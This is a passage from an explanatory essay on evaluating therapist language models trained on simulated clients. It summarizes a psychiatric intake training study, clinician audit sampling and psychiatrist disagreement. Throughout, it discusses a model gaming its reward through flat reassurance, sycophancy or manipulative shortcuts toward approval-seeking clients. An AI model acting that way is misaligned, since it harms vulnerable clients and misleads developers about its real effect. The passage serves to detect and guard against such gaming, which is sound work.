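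The same is true when the flaw is in the question. In therapy-talk, the instructions told gameable users to like affirmation, and another language model following those instructions would probably respond to it the same way. A developer can guard against this by using a different measure for held-out clients than for training. If the training reward is the immediate fall in Abe's belief, the held-out score could be the fall that remains after a setback. Flat reassurance scored 50 points on the first measure and 2 on the second, so the training and held-out curves would separate even if the same language model played both clients.

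An average can also hide harm to a few clients. If 2% of held-out clients are gameable and the model learns to raise their scores by 0.5, the average rises by only 0.01, which looks like a slight improvement. The held-out set therefore needs enough clients who depend heavily on the therapist's approval to plot their scores separately. If only their scores rise suddenly, that is a reason to read their transcripts.

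## Having clinicians check the results

A held-out client is still a language model and may be as easily reassured as the training clients. To rule this out, a developer needs people to play the client and clinicians to read the conversations. Medical schools have long used standardized patients, people who learn a case and play it the same way for every student. Most are actors or volunteers, though *Postgraduate trainees as simulated patients in psychiatric training* notes that some are recovered patients. But Kühne, Heinze and Weck (2020) report in *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision* that psychotherapy had made little use of the method to evaluate training.

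Standardized patients are expensive to recruit and train, and *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) treats their conversations as a practical stand-in for real ones, "not a perfect gold standard". An actor playing Abe isn't really hiding a résumé and doesn't hold Abe's belief, so if the actor reports that the belief fell from 80 to 55, that is a guess about how Abe would react. *Meeting a human, not a medical condition* (Potts, Gupta and Daly, 2026) mentions a similar doubt about whether a genuine therapeutic alliance can form with someone playing a patient. Standardized patients can report more reliably on the conversation itself, such as whether the therapist listened or pushed too hard.

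### Training a model for psychiatric intake

The October 2026 study by Schmidgall and colleagues at Google is the strongest published test of whether training on simulated patients carries over to patients played by people. They trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct psychiatric intake, a first interview in which a clinician takes a history, considers possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. Another Gemini model played the patients, and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the finished interviews.

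The simulated patients hold information back. In one test case, a software developer's employer has sent him for psychiatric clearance after he emailed executives about restructuring the company. He is manic because of the high-dose steroids he takes for asthma. He doesn't admit that he sleeps only an hour or two a night unless the interviewer asks directly. He doesn't say when he started the steroids unless the interviewer acknowledges his frustration and explains why the question matters.

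In training, the patient model works in two steps before each message:

1. It assesses the interviewer's last message and updates two hidden states. One is the patient's mood, such as anxious, frustrated or optimistic. The other is how the patient discloses information, for example truthfully, by downplaying it or by withholding it.
2. It writes the patient's reply based on the updated states, the case and the conversation so far.

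Both states start at random to keep the interviewing model from learning one routine that works every time. This is a sensible precaution against learned triggers, but the same language model still determines which messages improve every patient's mood.

The reward comes from the judge. In simplified notation, it is

$$R = 3C - F_{\text{clinical}} - F_{\text{adversarial}} - E,$$

with a minimum of −6 and a maximum of 3. $C$ is the judge's clinical score from 0 to 1. Each $F$ is the largest penalty from a group of safety failures, and $E$ covers technical errors and excessive length. Recommending a dangerous treatment costs 3 points, as much as a perfect clinical score earns, and missing a warning sign costs 2. Diagnosis and management make up about half of the clinical score, so a model can't earn a high reward through empathy alone.

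The patient's mood affects what the patient reveals, and therefore how well the model can diagnose, even though mood is not part of the reward. Training can therefore reinforce any method that gets guarded patients talking. Schmidgall and colleagues compare overcoming a patient's guardedness to motivational interviewing, but warn that a model trained without constraints could learn manipulative shortcuts. They recommend clinician oversight, audits for sycophancy, and safeguards outside the trained model. Their questionnaires covered empathy, honesty and respect for privacy, but included no direct question about whether the model had manipulated or pressured the patient.

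### The test with psychiatrists

In the human test, 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 cases. Each psychiatrist played each of their cases twice, at least 48 hours apart, once with the trained model and once with the untrained model. Both models had the same detailed instructions, and the psychiatrists didn't know which one they were talking to. Fifteen other psychiatrists then scored the transcripts, also without knowing which model had produced them. The trained model received the higher score in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%, 95% confidence interval 64% to 87%).

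| Measure | Scored by | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill, 1 to 5 | Readers | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | Readers | 33% | 68% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | Readers | 27% | 47% |
| Good communication practices followed | Patient players | 65% | 82% |
| Empathy, 1 to 5 | Patient players | 2.89 | 3.39 |
| Working alliance, 1 to 5 (21 pairs only) | Patient players | 2.48 | 2.45 |

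This is good evidence that the training carried over to human-played patients, but the gains were uneven. The readers' ratings rose most for history-taking, with a gain of 1.21 points for past medical history, while the gain for building a relationship with the patient was only 0.20 points and could be due to chance. The patient players often marked the alliance questions as not applicable to a single intake interview, so the study can't show whether training improved the alliance, which would matter more in therapy than at intake.

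The trained model also conducted much longer interviews, with a median of 60 turns compared with 8 for the untrained model, whose longest interview had 17. Some of the improvement may come simply from continuing to ask questions. Across cases, the difference in length correlated only weakly with the difference in score (0.18, which could be chance), so length alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the study didn't make an untrained model continue for 60 turns, which would have been a more direct test.

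### What the simulation got wrong

Schmidgall and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 60 cases, first replacing the human readers with the Gemini judge and then also replacing the human-played patients with simulated ones. They measured the size of the improvement as

$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean difference between the paired scores}}{\text{standard deviation of those differences}}.$$

If the differences follow a normal curve, $d_z$ also gives the share of pairs in which the trained model should score higher.

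| Patient | Scorer | $d_z$ | Pairs won by the trained model (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 | 76% |
| Psychiatrist | Gemini | 1.48 | 93% |
| Simulated | Gemini | 2.11 | 98% |

The simulation correctly showed an improvement but made it look about three times as large as the psychiatrists' scores did. Part of this gap arises because different psychiatrists scored the two transcripts in each pair, so the scores could differ just because one psychiatrist was stricter. This extra variation lowers $d_z$ even when the average improvement is the same.

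Using the same judge for both kinds of patient removes this problem. Gemini's clinical score rose by 0.34 with simulated patients and by 0.21 with patients played by humans. By the measure $D$ from the previous section, 0.13 points of the improvement in simulation, or nearly 40%, did not carry over to people.

The simulation was worse at predicting which cases would improve. Across the 60 cases, gains measured in simulation correlated at only 0.09 with gains measured by psychiatrists. When Gemini and the psychiatrists scored the same transcripts, the correlation was 0.40, so much of the mismatch appeared when the patient changed. Each psychiatrist held only one conversation per model for each case, and chance differences between conversations would lower any correlation. Even so, a developer couldn't use these simulated patients to tell which kinds of people the model helps most.

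The trained model's median interview took 16 turns with simulated patients and 60 with psychiatrists. Most likely, the simulated patients gave up information too easily, which would be a form of over-compliance. The two settings also used different software, and the study can't isolate the effect of that difference. The reward deducted a full point after 40 turns, so a typical interview with a psychiatrist was longer than training had favoured.

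Gemini, the judge, scored the trained model higher in 55 of the 60 pairs, including all 14 in which the psychiatrists did not. Gemini and the psychiatrists agreed on 68% of pairs, slightly less than the 72% expected by chance given how often each favoured the trained model. The judge therefore did not help find the cases where training had failed, which are the ones an auditor most needs to see.

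On 127 simulated cases, training raised the overall score by 0.270 when Gemini was the judge but by only 0.165 when OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna was. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the GPT model may be stricter, that training may have taught a style that Gemini scores highly, or both. They did not compare the GPT model's scores with the psychiatrists' ratings, so its lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

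The trained model was safer in simulation but still not reliable. In 256 cases designed to provoke dangerous mistakes, it failed to send an urgent case for urgent care 12.9% of the time, down from 30.5%. Many of the remaining failures were omissions, such as never asking the question that would have revealed a hidden crisis. A filter that checks the model's output can't catch these omissions.

The study's results apply only partly to a therapist model trained on the client's own reports. Intake ends with a diagnosis and a plan, whereas therapy has to bring about change over weeks. The reward came from a judge with a clinical checklist, and no real patients took part. Schmidgall and colleagues note that psychiatrists may play patients in an overly structured, textbook way. The psychiatrists decided when the interviewer had done enough for the patient to disclose something, so the test may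 have favoured textbook interviewing.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

The same approach can be adapted for a clinician audit, in which qualified clinicians carry out a structured review of a therapist model's conversations. The audit should include conversations from the untrained model, because clinicians who see only the trained model's conversations can't tell which faults came from training. It is also worth including conversations from an earlier checkpoint, since exploitation often appears late in training.

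To blind the readers, Schmidgall and colleagues gave the transcripts random codes, removed formatting that might identify the model, and didn't reveal what they expected to find. They couldn't hide the length of the interviews. Readers who see very long and very short conversations may guess that two systems are involved, so an audit should compare the models on conversations of similar length where possible.

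One improvement would be to have the same clinician read both conversations with a given client, in random order, so that a strict clinician would judge both strictly. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) used side-by-side comparisons to test an earlier version of the training method in general medicine. Clinicians preferred the trained model's work in 87.6% of 97 cases. This figure can't be compared directly with the 76.7% for psychiatric intake, because the task and the method of comparison were both different.

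Random sampling is the only way to estimate how common a problem is, but a small random sample can easily miss a rare one. If a share $p$ of conversations is manipulative, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen transcripts include none of them is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n.$$

At a rate of 2%, the smallest share of gameable users in therapy-talk, 50 transcripts would include no manipulative conversation 36% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample must satisfy

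$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3,$$

so the clinicians need to read 149 transcripts. If they find nothing in only 50, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 5.8%.

These figures assume that a clinician recognises manipulation every time. If clinicians recognise it only 60% of the time, the share of transcripts they would flag as manipulative falls from 2% to 1.2%, and they need to read 249 transcripts. A developer can estimate this detection rate by secretly adding conversations with a model known to be manipulative and counting how many the clinicians flag.

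Clinicians can save a lot of work by reading the conversations with the highest rewards, because exploitation raises the reward. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative and that half of those are among the 500 with the highest rewards. Then one in five of these 500 is manipulative, and a clinician who reads 14 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one manipulative conversation.

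Conversations that the scorers disagree about are also worth reading. If the client reports a great improvement and a transcript judge gives a low score, one of them is probably wrong. The clinicians should still read a random sample, because the scorers won't disagree when the same behavior wrongly raises both scores. To find targeting, the audit also needs matched conversations in which only one detail about the client changes.

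The results from these samples have to stay separate. Suppose the clinicians find 10 manipulative conversations among 50 with very high rewards, and one among 100 chosen at random from the rest. Pooling them gives a rate of 7.3%, which is far too high because the high-reward conversations are overrepresented. Those conversations make up only 5% of the total, so the correct estimate is

$$0.05 \times 20\% + 0.95 \times 1\% = 1.95\%.$$

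### Asking how the client got there

When clinicians answer a general question such as "was this good therapy?", a happy ending can influence their whole rating. They should therefore first read the conversation without seeing the client's final scores and answer questions about what happened in it.

| Question | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Who first stated the client's new conclusion? | Whether the therapist supplied the insight |
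| What evidence did the client consider before changing their mind? | Reassurance in place of guided discovery |
| What did the therapist do when the client became upset? | Steering away from painful subjects |
| Which problem or risk did the client raise that the therapist never followed up? | Dangerous omissions |
| Did the therapist keep pressing after the client declined to answer? | Pressure to disclose |
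| Would the replies suit a client with a different history? | Generic comfort |

The clinicians can then see the client's profile and final scores, and judge whether the improvement fits the conversation and would last through a setback. They need the profile to recognize some harms, such as encouraging an overspender to buy something.

Specific questions should work better than broad ones. In the psychiatric intake study, the case reviewers applied a similar standard to the scoring checklists. They rated the item "asks about sleep" low because it named only a topic. They preferred an item that stated what the interviewer had to find out, such as that the patient sleeps one or two hours a night and feels rested.

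More rating scales may not add much information. In the same study, the 18 ratings of clinical skill were so consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.963) that the paper suggests some were redundant or that the readers' overall impression influenced them all. A clinician who likes a conversation may rate everything about it highly, including skills the therapist barely used.

### How much psychiatrists disagree

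Even with careful questions, clinicians may disagree on what counts as a good reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote it.

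They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values below 0.40 count as poor. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. It was 0.204 for empathy and 0.186 for the severity of potential harm. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI systems, lists this study as having the highest stakes and the most disagreement of its notable cases.

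Part of the disagreement was about strictness. The most lenient psychiatrist's average rating was 4.19 and the strictest one's was 3.64. But on boundaries, the two used different standards. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because those replies didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient one accepted replies that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave 163 a 2. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for boundaries, which is worse than chance.

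In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat and not seek help again. The third considered whether a reply would suit people from different cultures, and what support they had. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. Ratings of replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts differed from their average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The gap is modest, but lower agreement about suicide risk is worrying.

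Jafari and colleagues conclude that better scales or longer discussions wouldn't resolve most of the disagreement. Their conclusion is persuasive for boundaries, where the psychiatrists could explain their conflicting standards, but less certain for the other factors. The ICC also falls when the replies are similar in quality, because there are fewer real differences to detect. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, and they rated single replies to invented messages, not whole conversations.

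Adding more clinicians helps when their disagreements are random. If the ICC for one clinician is $I$, the ICC for the average of $k$ clinicians is

$$I_k = \frac{kI}{1+(k-1)I}.$$

Reaching 0.60, the usual threshold for good agreement, would require averaging the ratings of four psychiatrists for active listening and 16 for boundaries. The average for boundaries would be stable, but it would be a compromise between psychiatrists who want an explicit disclaimer and those who don't, so a therapist model trained on it might learn a standard that none of them holds.

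An audit can reduce this problem by having clinicians record facts separately from value judgments. For example, they can record whether the therapist model said it was an AI, then judge whether it needed to. Comparing replies side by side removes differences in how strictly clinicians rate, but not differences in their priorities. Jafari and colleagues recommend that clinicians state their approach before they start, that developers report agreement for each factor, and that disputed replies go to further human review. For a therapist model, one clinician's report of serious danger should be enough to trigger that review, even if the others disagree.

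Clinicians may agree more when they use a scale designed for one kind of therapy. The CBT practitioners who rated Huang and colleagues' conversations agreed moderately well on most skills, although the two studies used different statistics. Agreement can't be measured in the intake study, because only one psychiatrist read each transcript.

Clinicians remain a better standard than language models because they can explain their reasons and take responsibility for a decision. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that language-model judges were unreliable on safety and relevance, with intraclass correlations of only 0.12 to 0.28 for absolute agreement. Clinicians' ratings should still be treated as informed opinions, and a small difference in average score between two versions of a therapist model shouldn't decide which one to release.

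### Following up real clients

A clinician who reads a transcript can judge whether the therapist worked well, but can't see what happened to the client afterwards. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues said that a reply telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive but "delay treatment for years". If Abe were a real client, the important questions would be whether he later showed his son the résumé, and what he believed about himself after his son found mistakes in it.

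Only follow-up of real clients can show whether a change in belief survives events like this, whether symptoms improve, and whether people become dependent on the chatbot or put off other treatment. Symptom questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 are unsuitable for a single conversation, but they suit follow-up because clients can repeat them a month or several months later. The study also needs a comparison group, since many people feel better over time without treatment. Researchers also have to contact clients who stop using the chatbot, because otherwise the results may leave out people it didn't help.

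Researchers could also use follow-up to test the training reward, by comparing each client's rating at the end of a conversation with the same rating weeks later. If the largest immediate improvements faded fastest, that would be evidence that the reward favoured reassurance. Developers could use the same data to correct the simulated clients' rules for relapse.

A model should be tested for obvious harm before real clients use it. Schmidgall and colleagues don't consider their system ready to work on its own, and they propose that the next step be studies with real patients, clinical oversight and long-term follow-up. Such studies can still miss rare harm. If a model seriously harms one client in 1,000, a study needs 2,995 clients for a 95% chance of including at least one such case, so clinicians would have to keep monitoring the model after its release.
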